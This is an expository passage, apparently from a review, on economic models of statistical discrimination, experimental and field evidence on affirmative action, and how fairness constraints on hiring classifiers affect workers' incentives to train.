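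Small groups have an additional disadvantage, because adapting a workplace costs the same however many people benefit. If B makes up only 10 per cent of workers in this example, the same formulas give no investment as the only equilibrium for B, while the larger group can still reach full investment. Even if every B worker trained, only 30 per cent of firms would find it worthwhile to adapt, and at that level only about 28 per cent of B workers would choose to train.

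Craig and Fryer then consider a rule requiring firms to make job offers to the same share of each group. In Coate and Loury's model, this rule eliminates any equilibrium in which some W workers train and no B workers do. In the two-sided model, such an equilibrium can still exist because firms can satisfy the rule at no cost if B workers do not apply.

The rule can even cause B workers to stop training, but only if few of them were training and few firms were adapting their workplaces to attract them before the rule. Suppose a few firms have made these adaptations to attract the few B workers they expect to be qualified. The rule would make them offer jobs to many other B applicants, on whom they expect to lose money. If the expected losses are large enough, the firms will no longer want B workers to apply and will stop adapting their workplaces, which leaves B workers with no reason to train.

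A quota based on actual hires prevents firms from using a lack of applicants as an excuse. But if no B workers apply, a firm can comply only by hiring no one from the other group, and if a few do apply, firms may lower B's standard so far that training becomes pointless. A large wage subsidy can also backfire, because firms have no reason to improve if workers will apply to them anyway.

Craig and Fryer offer what they call preliminary evidence for policies that address both sides. It comes from Year Up and Per Scholas, two American programmes that train disadvantaged young people and connect them with employers. Randomized trials found that participants earned about 30 per cent more than the control group, while an analysis of 207 other training programmes found an average gain of 9.3 per cent. The two programmes may differ from the others in more than employer involvement, so the comparison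 does not show that this involvement caused the larger gains.

### Search instead of one random match

In Coate and Loury's model, each worker meets one employer at random. In search models, people look for a match over time, and discrimination can arise even when employers can see workers' skills. In a model by Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked, which Fang and Moro describe, firms observe perfectly who is skilled but must decide whether to look for workers in both groups or only in W.

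If firms search only for W workers, a skilled B worker gets a job only by finding a firm himself. B workers are therefore unemployed for longer, accept lower wages, and have less reason to train. A firm earns more from a skilled B worker than from a skilled W worker, because it pays the B worker less. It still does not look for B workers, because too few of them are skilled. This equilibrium exists if firms' own searches account for a large enough share of the contacts between firms and workers.

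Discrimination can also arise between equally skilled groups. Gu and Norman (2020), in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, keep fixed wages, random matching and a noisy signal, but assume that the same share of each group is qualified from the start. The important decision is whether a qualified unemployed worker accepts a poor job or waits for a better one.

Suppose 20 qualified and 20 unqualified members of a group are looking for work. If 10 of the qualified ones settle for poor jobs, the qualified share of those still looking falls from a half to a third. Employers offering better jobs then set a higher standard for the group, so waiting for a better job becomes less worthwhile and more qualified workers settle for poor ones.

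A hiring quota eliminates all the discriminatory equilibria in this model. Employers meet the quota by lowering the standard for the disadvantaged group, which gives its qualified members a better chance of a good job and more reason to wait for one. The lower standard cannot discourage training because training isn't part of the model. A quota can therefore work or fail depending on whether the disadvantaged group lacks skills or has skilled members in the wrong jobs.

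### Discrimination without several equilibria in one group

In Coate and Loury's model, employers can treat two groups differently only if each group on its own has several possible equilibria. Unequal treatment can arise without this condition in Moro and Norman's model and in the two search models. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) shows that a rating system can create a similar division between groups even though nobody chooses how much to train.

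Their model resembles an online marketplace. Sellers have either high or low quality, which changes at random over time. Each has a good or a bad rating, and after a sale the platform corrects a wrong rating with some fixed probability. Buyers choose which sellers to approach using the rating and the seller's group. For sellers with a good rating, the share who really have high quality is

1 − δ/(2δ + αψ)

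where δ is the rate at which quality changes, ψ is the rate at which these sellers make sales, and α is the probability that a sale corrects a wrong rating.

For example, suppose that quality changes once a year on average and that α is 0.5. If well-rated sellers make eight sales a year in one group and two in the other, 83 per cent of them have high quality in the first group and 67 per cent in the second. Good ratings are more reliable in the first group because frequent sales expose sellers whose quality has dropped. Buyers therefore have a reason to keep preferring that group, even though the platform treats both groups identically.

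Discrimination affects only sellers with good ratings. If buyers pay more attention to the badly rated members of one group, the platform discovers the good ones and raises their ratings. Those who still have a bad rating are then worse on average, so buyers lose interest in them.

Che and colleagues find that a discriminatory equilibrium exists if buyers and sellers can find each other easily and ratings correct themselves at an intermediate speed. Equal treatment is always an equilibrium too, but it may be unstable, in which case a small shift in buyers' attention grows into lasting discrimination. Making an online market work better could therefore create discrimination.

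People can also create the groups themselves. In a model by Fang, which Fang and Moro describe, no one trains if employers treat all workers alike. Employers then start to favour people who take part in a visible activity unrelated to productivity. Skilled workers gain more from this preference, so they are more willing to take part even if they dislike the activity, and participants become more skilled on average than other workers. Participants are better off than before, and the others are no worse off. This result would not carry over to race or sex, which people cannot take up to signal their skill.

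### Mistaken beliefs

In every equilibrium of the Coate–Loury model, employers are right about how many members of each group are qualified. If employers temporarily underestimate a group, fewer of its members can end up becoming qualified, which confirms the employers' belief. If the error persists, it can eliminate the equilibrium in which more of the group is qualified.

Suppose that employers in the original worked example always underestimate the share of B workers who are qualified by a quarter. If half are qualified, employers believe that 37.5 per cent are and set a standard of 0.625. About 46 per cent of B workers then train, employers underestimate that figure too, and the decline continues until no B workers train. An auditor at that point would find no mistake, because employers would believe that no B workers are qualified and would be right. If employers underestimated the share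 by only a fifth, the decline would stop with 43 per cent of B workers qualified.

Workers can be mistaken as well. Craig and Fryer describe a model by Filippin in which minority workers wrongly believe that employers are biased, so they make little effort and do not get promoted. Since they never try harder, they never find out that employers would have promoted them if they had.

Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026) show in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* that better information about individuals does not always narrow a pay gap. Their model follows Phelps rather than Coate and Loury, so skills are fixed and employers' beliefs do not affect training. Observable information may also reveal more about one group than the other.

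Better information affects a group's average pay in two ways. Firms can match workers to tasks more accurately, which never lowers average pay. They also rely less on their prior opinion of the group, which raises average pay for a group they underrate and lowers it for one they overrate.

Even if firms underrate both groups, information can help one much more than the other. In an invented example, half of each group is skilled, but firms believe that only 10 per cent of W and 1 per cent of B are. A skilled worker produces 1 and an unskilled worker produces nothing. Without a test, W workers earn 0.10 and B workers 0.01, a gap of 0.09. Firms then introduce a test that is right 90 per cent of the time for both groups. A good result raises a firm's estimate that a worker is skilled from 10 to 50 per cent for W, but only from 1 to 8 per cent for B. Average pay rises to 0.26 for W and 0.04 for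 B, so the gap more than doubles. A perfect test would eliminate the gap. Escudé and colleagues conclude that information is certain to narrow the gap only under stringent conditions.

### Which equilibrium will occur

The main objection to the Coate–Loury model is that it does not predict which equilibrium will occur. It can explain equally well why two identical groups have different skills or the same skills. This also limits what it can predict about policy. Fang and Moro note that comparing outcomes with and without affirmative action generally depends on which equilibrium one expects in each case.

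One reply is that a market's history determines its equilibrium, as it does under Coate and Loury's simple adjustment process. Kim and Loury reach a similar conclusion in their work on collective reputation, where workers look ahead. In the earlier example based on their equations, expectations decide the outcome only if between 57 and 62 per cent of the group is qualified. The objection therefore applies to a much narrower range than the static model suggests, at least with those payoffs.

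Other dynamic models show how an old disadvantage can last. Fang and Moro describe one by Antonovics in which parents pay for their children's education, so a group that starts with few skills can remain poor for generations. In another, by Levin, workers arrive one at a time, which avoids the question of how a whole generation coordinates its decisions. Discrimination can still last long after a government improves the disadvantaged group's access to resources.

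Blume's model leads to a different result: chance outweighs history in the very long run. The two results may not conflict over the period that matters for policy, because in a large market history could still determine the outcome for many generations.

Some models also explain how a difference between the groups could begin. In both the ratings model and Gu and Norman's search model, equal treatment can be unstable, so a tiny accidental difference may grow. Onuchic describes work by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself over time if employers learn about individual workers from their successes, but workers who start out almost equally promising can have very different careers if employers learn from failures.

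None of this explains why discrimination follows race or sex rather than some other visible trait. Onuchic concludes that economic theory explains little about which groups suffer discrimination. In a few models, group size matters, because firms have less reason to adapt to a small group or because a large group is harder to exclude from better jobs. To explain the rest, economists have to look to history outside the model, including periods when exclusion was open and legal.

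| Assumption | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wages are fixed | Firms compete on wages and need workers in both jobs | Discrimination survives and W can gain from it; a quota can fail and can lower B's pay |
| Contracts are simple | Workers post a bond | The stereotype can disappear if workers can afford the bond and courts can enforce it |
| Workers either train or do not | Workers choose how much to train | Patronizing equilibria disappear |
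| Employers only assign jobs | Employers also invest in each group | Pessimism on either side can sustain the stereotype; an equal-offer rule can end investment in B |
| Matching is random | Firms choose which group to search | Discrimination survives even if firms can see who is skilled |
| Workers meet one employer | Workers keep searching and may settle for a poor job | Discrimination can arise between equally skilled groups; a hiring quota ends it |
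| One group alone has several equilibria | Buyers use ratings to choose sellers | Discrimination can arise without several equilibria in one group, and without any training decision |
| Beliefs are accurate | Employers persistently underestimate B | B can lose its better equilibrium |

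## Testing the predictions in the laboratory and in labour markets

The Coate–Loury model makes four claims that evidence could support or contradict:

- Employers' expectations change how much workers train.
- Two groups with the same abilities can end up with different skills.
- A rule of equal hiring rates can raise a disadvantaged group's training or lower it.
- The group's gains from a policy may or may not outlast it.

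All four predictions are hard to check in a real labour market, where researchers rarely know what employers believe, how accurate their tests are or what training costs each worker. A skill gap between two groups is weak evidence for the model, because unequal schooling could also produce one. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the training costs and ask participants what they believe, though the participants are usually students playing for small sums.

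### Whether low expectations reduce effort

The strongest field evidence on the first claim comes from French supermarkets. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of one chain. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked under different managers on different days and could not choose their manager. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which records how quickly a person links North African names with words such as "incompetent". About two-thirds of the managers showed moderate or severe bias.

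When they worked under more biased managers, cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers did not slow down in the same way, so bad management in general does not explain the effect. On average, minority cashiers served about 2 per cent more customers than majority cashiers, a difference that could be due to chance, but they served 9 per cent more under unbiased managers.

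These results show that a manager's attitude can lower a worker's performance, but not for the reason Coate and Loury proposed. Cashiers' performance changed from one day to the next, which differences in training cannot explain. Glover and colleagues think that biased managers had less contact with minority cashiers. In a later survey, which half of the workers answered, minority cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers in general had worked better under managers they remembered. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them. The researchers could not rule out that these managers unintentionally brought negative stereotypes to mind.

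The study also suggests how such bias could affect hiring. The chain paid minority and majority cashiers the same wage, but managers' bias lowered the output of the minority cashiers it hired, so it had a reason to hold minority applicants to a higher standard. That would explain why the minority cashiers it hired did better than their majority colleagues when the manager was unbiased. This feedback loop resembles the one in the model, but it can occur even if workers don't change how much they train.

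The claim also depends on employers acting on what they believe. In *The Inelastic Demand for Affirmative Action*, Getik, Islam and Samahita asked online participants to act as employers and decide whether to use affirmative action for women. About a third consistently did so, and changing participants' beliefs about the productivity of men and women made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the model's account of employers, because the participants chose a policy rather than setting a standard for applicants.

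### Whether identical groups can diverge

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created a new stereotype in a laboratory experiment. They ran 15 sessions with 268 participants at the University of California, Irvine, and randomly made each person a firm, a green worker or a purple worker. In each round, they randomly paired every worker with a firm. The worker decided whether to pay for training, and the firm, which saw the worker's colour but not the training decision, chose whether to hire.

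When training cost the normal 200 tokens, a worker gained from it only if the chance of being hired was at least two in three. A firm gained from hiring a worker only if the chance that the worker had trained was also at least two in three. The expectation that all workers would train and be hired was therefore self-confirming, as was the expectation that none would.

For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers 600 tokens, more than they could ever gain from it. From round 11, it cost every worker 200. All participants could see each colour's average training and hiring rates over all earlier rounds.

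The purple workers' early disadvantage continued after its cause had ended. Dianat and colleagues report in a 2018 version of their paper that, in rounds 11 to 20, 86 per cent of green workers and 61 per cent of purple workers trained, and firms hired 87 per cent of green workers and 57 per cent of purple ones. In round 20, the hiring rates were 79 and 43 per cent, so the gap was not closing. This outcome was not inevitable, since the hiring gap in three of the 15 sessions was not statistically significant at the 1 per cent level.

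Because the experimenters assigned colours at random, neither ability nor existing prejudice can explain the gap. Firms also do not seem to have come to dislike purple workers during the game, since when they acted against their own stated beliefs, they hired purple workers at least as often as green ones.

This is good evidence for Arrow's general idea, but it does not test the feature that Coate and Loury added. In their model, a worker who is certain of getting the better job has no reason to train, whereas in this experiment such a worker has the strongest reason to. An easy standard therefore could not make purple workers complacent, so a patronizing equilibrium was impossible.

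Dianat and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof that did use Coate and Loury's setting. In that experiment, discrimination emerged more easily and was stronger when workers competed with each other.

### Whether equal hiring rates raise or lower training

In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) ran the Coate–Loury model as an experiment, with people as workers and a computer as the employers. They compared a benign case, in which the model predicts that the equal-rate rule will end the stereotype, with a patronizing case, in which it predicts that the stereotype will survive. Participants' behaviour matched most features of the predicted benign outcome but departed from the predicted patronizing one.

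In an earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) attribute participants' excessive training to a "certainty effect", the tendency to value a sure thing more than the odds justify. In Coate and Loury's pass/unclear/fail example, training guarantees the better job once the rule is in force.

*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) extended the experiment by removing the rule as well as introducing it. It also added a worsening case, in which the rule should make B workers train less. Ninety students at Deakin University in Melbourne, 30 for each case, played B workers taking the pass/unclear/fail test. A computer made the decisions for employers and W workers.

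In each round a student drew a training cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it. The better job paid 100 points more than the ordinary one. Students played ten rounds before the rule, 15 under it and ten after it. The instructions did not mention groups or affirmative action, so students noticed only that their chances of getting the better job had changed.

| Case | Share who train | Before the rule | Under the rule | After the rule |
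|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | Predicted | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| | Observed | 45% | 51% | 48% |
| Patronizing | Predicted | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| | Observed | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| Worsening | Predicted | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| | Observed | 59% | 46% | 48% |

Students trained much more than the model predicts at every stage. Before the rule, training in the benign and patronizing cases raised the chance of the better job from zero to only 10 per cent, so it was worth about 10 points. Only about a tenth of the costs students drew were that low, but they paid for training more than 40 per cent of the time, though less often when the cost was high. A taste for certainty cannot fully explain this, since training made nothing certain at this stage. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that students may have been optimistic, trying to please the experimenters or reacting to change as such. Training rose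 at first after five of the six policy changes, but the increases tended to fade.

The worsening case is the most important test of Coate and Loury's warning. Training fell from 59 to 46 per cent under the rule, as predicted, and was 38 per cent in the last three rounds. But in the researchers' regressions, which allow for a trend over time, introducing the rule has no significant effect. In the patronizing case, the raw figures show a fall, but the same method gives an estimated increase.

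The two readings are hard to tell apart because every session followed the same sequence. No students played all the rounds without the rule, so nobody knows how far training would have fallen anyway. Under the rule, training declined over time in the patronizing and worsening cases but hardly at all in the benign case. This pattern is consistent with the rule gradually discouraging training. If it did, the trend estimated in the regressions may include part of the rule's effect. With only nine sessions, however, the difference under the rule between the benign case and the other two was not statistically significant.

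A school experiment gives more encouraging evidence about equal rates. In *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2020) describe offering pupils in grades five to eight cash prizes of different sizes for their rank in a mathematics exam. Two adjacent grades competed against each other, and the younger pupils were the disadvantaged group because they had studied a year less mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to an open contest or to one that reserved a proportional share of the prizes for the younger grade.

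Cotton and colleagues' theory predicts that reserved prizes will make most of the younger pupils work harder, because they now have a realistic chance of winning a good prize, while a few of the strongest will work less. They report that pupils responded much as predicted. An early account, *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, lists exam performance among the outcomes measured.

The experiment contradicts the general belief that preferences reduce effort, but it does not refute Coate and Loury's argument. Nobody in the experiment had to guess whether a pupil had studied, so there was no stereotype to confirm. Pupils with reserved prizes also had to outscore others in the same grade to win a larger prize, whereas in a patronizing equilibrium employers give workers the better job so readily that they can often get it without training.

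### During a hiring subsidy and after it

Dianat and colleagues first created discrimination against purple workers, then paid firms to hire them. They used three policies: 200 tokens per hire for ten rounds, 900 tokens for ten rounds, and 200 tokens for 20 rounds. The smaller payment made hiring worthwhile if the firm thought there was at least an even chance that the worker had trained. The larger payment made hiring worthwhile whatever the firm believed. The "before" columns cover the ten rounds in which training already cost both colours the same.

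| Subsidy | Workers | Hiring before | Hiring during | Hiring after | Training before | Training during | Training after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200, ten rounds | Purple | 52% | 70% | 42% | 50% | 65% | 48% |
| | Green | 89% | 73% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 80% |
| 900, ten rounds | Purple | 54% | 86% | 52% | 58% | 69% | 59% |
| | Green | 90% | 72% | 78% | 89% | 78% | 83% |
| 200, 20 rounds | Purple | 63% | 85% | 63% | 75% | 88% | 67% |
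| | Green | 83% | 69% | 71% | 83% | 74% | 80% |

While the subsidies lasted, firms hired far more purple workers, and more purple workers trained. The hiring gap disappeared under the smaller, shorter subsidy and reversed under the other two. The gap changed partly because firms hired fewer green workers, although the payoff from hiring them was the same as before.

After the subsidies ended, firms hired purple workers no more often than they had at the start. Dianat and colleagues see a more lasting benefit from the 20-round subsidy, because the hiring gap fell from 20 percentage points before it to 8 afterwards. But the gap narrowed because the hiring rate for green workers fell, while the rate for purple workers was 63 per cent both before and after.

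The 2018 version reports somewhat better results for the long subsidy. It leaves out the sessions in which discrimination had not clearly taken hold. In the remaining sessions, purple workers' hiring rate rose from 66 per cent before the long subsidy to 76 per cent after it. That increase was not statistically significant, but firms' estimates of how many purple workers trained rose by a significant 17 points.

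These results are a problem for Coate and Loury's simple adjustment process, in which employers' next belief equals the latest share of trained workers. Under the 900-token subsidy, 69 per cent of purple workers trained, and under the 20-round subsidy, 88 per cent did. Both figures are above the two-thirds that firms needed, so hiring should have continued without the payment.

It did not continue because firms' beliefs changed more slowly than workers' behaviour. In the two treatments with a ten-round subsidy, the beliefs firms stated while it was in place would have justified hiring a purple worker without the subsidy in only 42 and 47 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for the 20-round subsidy.

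The design may have contributed to this, because participants saw averages over the whole session, including the rounds in which purple workers could not afford to train. Combining the rates for each stage puts purple workers' average training rate at about 41, 47 and 64 per cent by the end of the three subsidies, respectively. A firm that relied on this record would have stopped hiring them, even though most had recently trained. Firms did not simply follow the record, and real employers may rely on recent experience more or less than these firms did. Still, the experiment shows that a policy can change workers' behaviour and end before employers notice.

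### Whether gains last in real workplaces

Evidence from American firms is more favourable to temporary policies. Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required larger federal contractors to make "good faith" efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Because firms gained and lost contracts at different times, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) could track workplaces between 1978 and 2004 as they became subject to the rules and as they ceased to be.

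The black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace first came under the rules, and by a further 0.8 points in the five years after it left them. These were large changes for the period. Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between black and white people.

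Firms that later won another contract showed no more persistence in hiring black workers than those that did not, which is evidence against the idea that firms kept hiring them in the hope of winning one. The cost of replacing employees could explain why the black share did not fall, but not why it kept rising.

The finding supports the hope that gains can outlast a policy, but Coate and Loury's mechanism probably does not explain it. Applying the rules to one workplace would hardly have affected whether black workers in the area trained, and in the Coate–Loury model a lone employer would return to its old standard as soon as the rules stopped applying.

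Miller's explanation is closer to Phelps's. The rules gave firms a reason to improve how they screened applicants, for example by developing job tests, training personnel staff or building ties with schools and employment agencies. A firm that has paid for better screening has no reason to abandon it. Miller's evidence for this is suggestive but doesn't rule out other explanations. Employers may have changed their beliefs about black workers, or black employees may have made a workplace more attractive to other black applicants.

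Estimates of the policy's effect vary widely. According to Miller, earlier work by Kurtulus implies that the rules raised the black share by less than 0.1 points and that the effect disappeared within four years of a firm gaining a contract. Miller argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they count former contractors, which are still hiring more black workers, as firms without the policy. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) uses a method based on Miller's and finds no effect on employment shares or hiring for any minority group between 2000 and 2014. Employers cannot learn from a rule that does not change hiring, so the later period provides little evidence on whether gains last.

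American courts imposed racial hiring quotas on many police departments in the 1970s. Conrad Miller cites a study by Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal, who found that the black share of officers stopped growing when the quotas ended but did not fall. But officers can stay for decades, so the share might hold steady for years even if departments hired fewer black recruits.

California banned affirmative action by the state in 1996. Feltovich and colleagues cite work by Myers suggesting that minority employment then fell sharply compared with the rest of the country. Such a fall would be consistent with a patronizing equilibrium, but also with employers having been prejudiced all along and hiring minority workers only under pressure.

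### How common patronizing outcomes are

None of these studies estimates how often equal-rate rules lead to patronizing outcomes. Laboratory experiments cannot do so, because the experimenters choose the payoffs that make such outcomes possible. Even with payoffs chosen for this purpose, Kidd and colleagues did not reproduce the patronizing outcome, and the results of Feltovich and colleagues depend on how one treats the trend over time.

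Employment figures alone cannot identify a patronizing outcome either. A researcher would have to show that employers held B workers to a lower standard because of the rule and that fewer B workers trained as a result. The American studies of contractors and police measured employment but not training. Miller's findings on contractors are some evidence against widespread patronizing outcomes, since firms that had found their new recruits less capable would have had little reason to keep increasing the black share. But the contractor rules were looser than an equal-rate rule and may not have pushed employers far enough to cause such outcomes.

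Opinion surveys are not a substitute for these measurements. In an experiment, Deshpande, Gille and colleagues (*Merit, Identity, and Redistribution*, 2026) found that people can regard beneficiaries of affirmative action as less competent because of their identity, yet not penalize them when allocating resources. This stigma could exist even if the beneficiaries were fully qualified, whereas in a patronizing equilibrium the low opinion is accurate.

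## Replacing the employer with a classifier and choosing a fairness constraint

Some of the laboratory experiments used a computer to play the employers. Since about 2017, researchers on algorithmic fairness have made a similar substitution in theory. They keep Coate and Loury's workers, who decide whether to train, and replace the employer with a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones. They can then ask whether any given fairness constraint will lead the group that starts behind to train more or less, as Coate and Loury asked about affirmative action. Hu and Chen's 2018 paper on temporary jobs was an early example.

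Patty and Penn compare research on statistical discrimination with research on algorithmic fairness. Both fields study the thresholds that a decision-maker applies to two groups. Economists of discrimination start from the decision-maker's interests and ask why the thresholds differ, while fairness researchers ask which pairs of thresholds treat applicants fairly. Their example is Chicago's traffic cameras. ProPublica found that in 2020, households in mostly black areas received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in mostly white areas. A fairness researcher would ask how to reduce the disparity, while an economist of discrimination would ask why the city used the cameras and whether it wanted safety or revenue.

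For hiring, the most important difference is that fairness research usually treats workers' qualifications as fixed, while workers in Coate and Loury's model choose whether to become qualified.

### Translating the model

| Coate–Loury model | Hiring system with a classifier |
|---|---|
| Signal θ | Score |
| Standard s | Threshold |
| Belief π about a group | Base rate: the share of the group that is qualified in the training data |
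| Payoff ratio r | Weight on a correct acceptance relative to a mistaken one |
| Employers revise their beliefs | The firm retrains the classifier on newer data |
| Self-confirming belief | A base rate that retraining reproduces |
| Equal-rate rule | Demographic parity |

The first two rows are easy to misread. Many classifiers report the probability that an applicant is qualified. If the training data include group membership, that probability already combines the applicant's signal with the group's base rate, as Bayes' rule requires. A firm might then accept everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of being qualified. This looks like one rule for all, but in the original worked example it sets a standard of 0.5 for a group that is 50 per cent qualified and 0.85 for a group that is 15 per cent qualified. Coate and Loury's employers discriminate in exactly this way, by applying a single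 threshold to the probability. "Threshold" below therefore means a cut-off on the signal, before it is combined with the base rate.

The translation also gives the investment incentive a simple form. Since the TPR is 1 − F_q(s) and the FPR is 1 − F_u(s),

β(s) = ω[F_u(s) − F_q(s)] = ω(TPR − FPR)

Under any decision rule, including one that uses lotteries or hundreds of variables, a worker deciding whether to train needs to know only two things about the rule, the chance of being hired if trained (TPR) and the chance of being hired if untrained (FPR). The share of a group that trains is G(ω(TPR − FPR)).

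Equalized odds makes the true positive rate and the false positive rate the same in every group, so it gives every group the same incentive to train. If training costs also have the same distribution in every group, the groups end up equally qualified. Komiyama and Shimao proved this in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018) for a market in which a firm uses a trained classifier.

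Equalizing only the TPR, a weaker requirement called equal opportunity, does not guarantee equal incentives to train. Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium meets this requirement because every qualified worker in both groups gets the better job. But the FPR is 20 per cent for W and 37 per cent for B, so B workers gain less from training. Equalized odds is stricter than equal incentives require. A group with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 40 per cent has the same incentive to train as one with rates of 60 and 10 per cent, because the two rates differ by 50 percentage points in both groups.

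### Three constraints in the same market

The pass/unclear/fail example shows how much the choice of constraint matters. The firm starts in the discriminatory state, giving the benefit of the doubt to W but not to B. W makes up 95 per cent of the population, and 56 per cent of W is qualified in every round. The firm retrains its classifier after each round, so its estimate of B's base rate is the share of B workers who trained in the previous round.

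| Constraint | B's TPR | B's FPR | Share of B qualified in the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70% | 0% | 49% |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 37% | 44% |
| Equalized odds | 100% | 20% | 56% |
| Predictive parity | 100% | 20% | 56% |

Demographic parity requires the firm to give the better job to the same share of each group, but it doesn't constrain the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The firm fills its quota with B workers who failed the test, which shrinks that gap for group B.

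Under equalized odds, the firm must choose one TPR and one FPR for all workers. Because the test works the same way for both groups, this constraint works like Coate and Loury's colour-blind rule. The firm acts on the average base rate of all workers, which here is high enough for it to accept unclear results from both groups. In the first round, only 49 per cent of B workers are qualified, so the firm loses a little on them. Because B workers now face the same TPR and FPR as W workers, 56 per cent of them train, and the firm then gains on them.

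Predictive parity also works in this market, though more slowly. In the discriminatory state, all the B workers in the better job are qualified, compared with 86 per cent of the W workers. The firm can equalize those figures at the lowest cost by accepting about 68 per cent of B workers with unclear results. The share of all B workers who are qualified then rises to 54 per cent, then 55, and approaches 56. But predictive parity does not constrain a firm that accepts nobody from a group, because an auditor has no accepted workers from that group to compare.

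Equalized odds still constrains the firm in that case. In the original worked example, half of W and none of B are qualified. If the groups are the same size, demographic parity leads the firm to promote nobody, and training collapses in both groups. Equalized odds leads it to set a common threshold of 0.75, based on an average base rate of 25 per cent. At that threshold 32 per cent of each group trains, and after a few rounds of retraining both groups reach 50 per cent. If B made up more than 70 per cent of the population, however, the average base rate would start below the tipping point of 15 per cent, and both groups would end with no qualified workers.

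Like the colour-blind rule, equalized odds makes the groups equal without guaranteeing that they do well. In the pass/unclear/fail market, a firm satisfies equalized odds if it accepts only workers who pass, from either group. Both groups then stay at 49 per cent qualified, as B did before any policy. This self-confirming state also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity, so an auditor who checked all three would find no violation, although both groups and the firm could be better off.

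A regulator could check equalized odds without seeing every signal, whereas enforcing the colour-blind rule would require seeing them all. But to calculate a true positive rate, the regulator has to know how many rejected applicants were qualified.

### The incompatibility theorem and a way around it

In 2016 and 2017, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in one paper and Alexandra Chouldechova in another proved that the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity in the COMPAS dispute was general. As Patty and Penn state the theorem, a rule can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

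The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of accepted people who are qualified. Then

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [π/(1 − π)] × (TPR/FPR)

The left-hand side is the odds that an accepted person is qualified. It equals the odds for the group as a whole, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the error rates. For the imaginary rule applied earlier to 100 applicants from each group, the factor was 80/20, or 4. It turned W's odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, and B's odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 1. If the factor is the same for both groups and the base rates differ, the PPVs have to differ too. (A rule that never accepts an unqualified person is an exception, because its PPV is 100 per cent in every group.)

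Demographic parity runs into the same obstacle. The share of a group that a rule accepts is

FPR + π(TPR − FPR)

If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their acceptance rates can match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The classifier is then no better than a lottery, and applicants have no reason to train.

Researchers mostly took the theorem to mean that society must choose which kind of fairness to give up. They saw equal base rates as only of mathematical interest because they assumed that whoever designs the rule could not influence them. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, point out that when people respond to the rule, its designer may be able to bring the base rates together.

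The pass/unclear/fail market is a small example. On the day equalized odds takes effect, 49 per cent of B and 56 per cent of W are qualified. The firm gives the better job to 59 per cent of B and 65 per cent of W, and 83 and 86 per cent of those workers, respectively, are qualified. The rule therefore fails demographic parity and predictive parity, as the theorem implies. Once a new round of workers has responded, both groups are 56 per cent qualified and the rule satisfies all three criteria, so an auditor who measured only the first day would report a conflict that does not last.

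### What equalized odds can cost

Komiyama and Shimao also estimated the effects of each constraint with a real classifier. Their data came from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a sample of Americans since they were teenagers in 1997. The classifier used school records, attitudes, behaviour and location to predict whether each of 2,028 white and 782 black respondents had a grade average of at least 3.0. They treated respondents with such grades as qualified. They used 2015 incomes to set the firm's gain from a qualified worker at $6,457, and both its loss on an unqualified one and the worker's gain from the job at $6,036. They gave both groups the same training costs and then calculated the best equilibrium under each policy.

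| Policy | Gap in qualified share | Total welfare per applicant | Firm's part of it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No constraint | 9.8 points | $2,339 | $1,614 |
| Colour-blind | 8.8 points | $2,305 | $1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8 points | $2,411 | $1,565 |
| Equalized odds | 0 points | $1,412 | $1,004 |

The zero in the last row follows from Komiyama and Shimao's theorem when training costs are equal. The simulation adds an estimate of the loss in total welfare, which is 40 per cent. The classifier predicted white respondents' grades more accurately than black respondents' grades. The firm could not improve the weaker predictions, so it had to meet the constraint by discarding information about white applicants. It used a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, which adds randomness to decisions until the error rates match. Both groups then have the same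 gap between TPR and FPR, and this gap can be no larger than the less accurate score allows, which limits everyone's incentive to train.

Demographic parity, by contrast, widened the gap in skills and raised total welfare by about 3 per cent, although Komiyama and Shimao write in their introduction that all three constraints tend to lower welfare. They explain in an appendix that the threshold for white applicants had been below the level that gives applicants the most incentive to train. Parity led the firm to raise it, and more white applicants trained.

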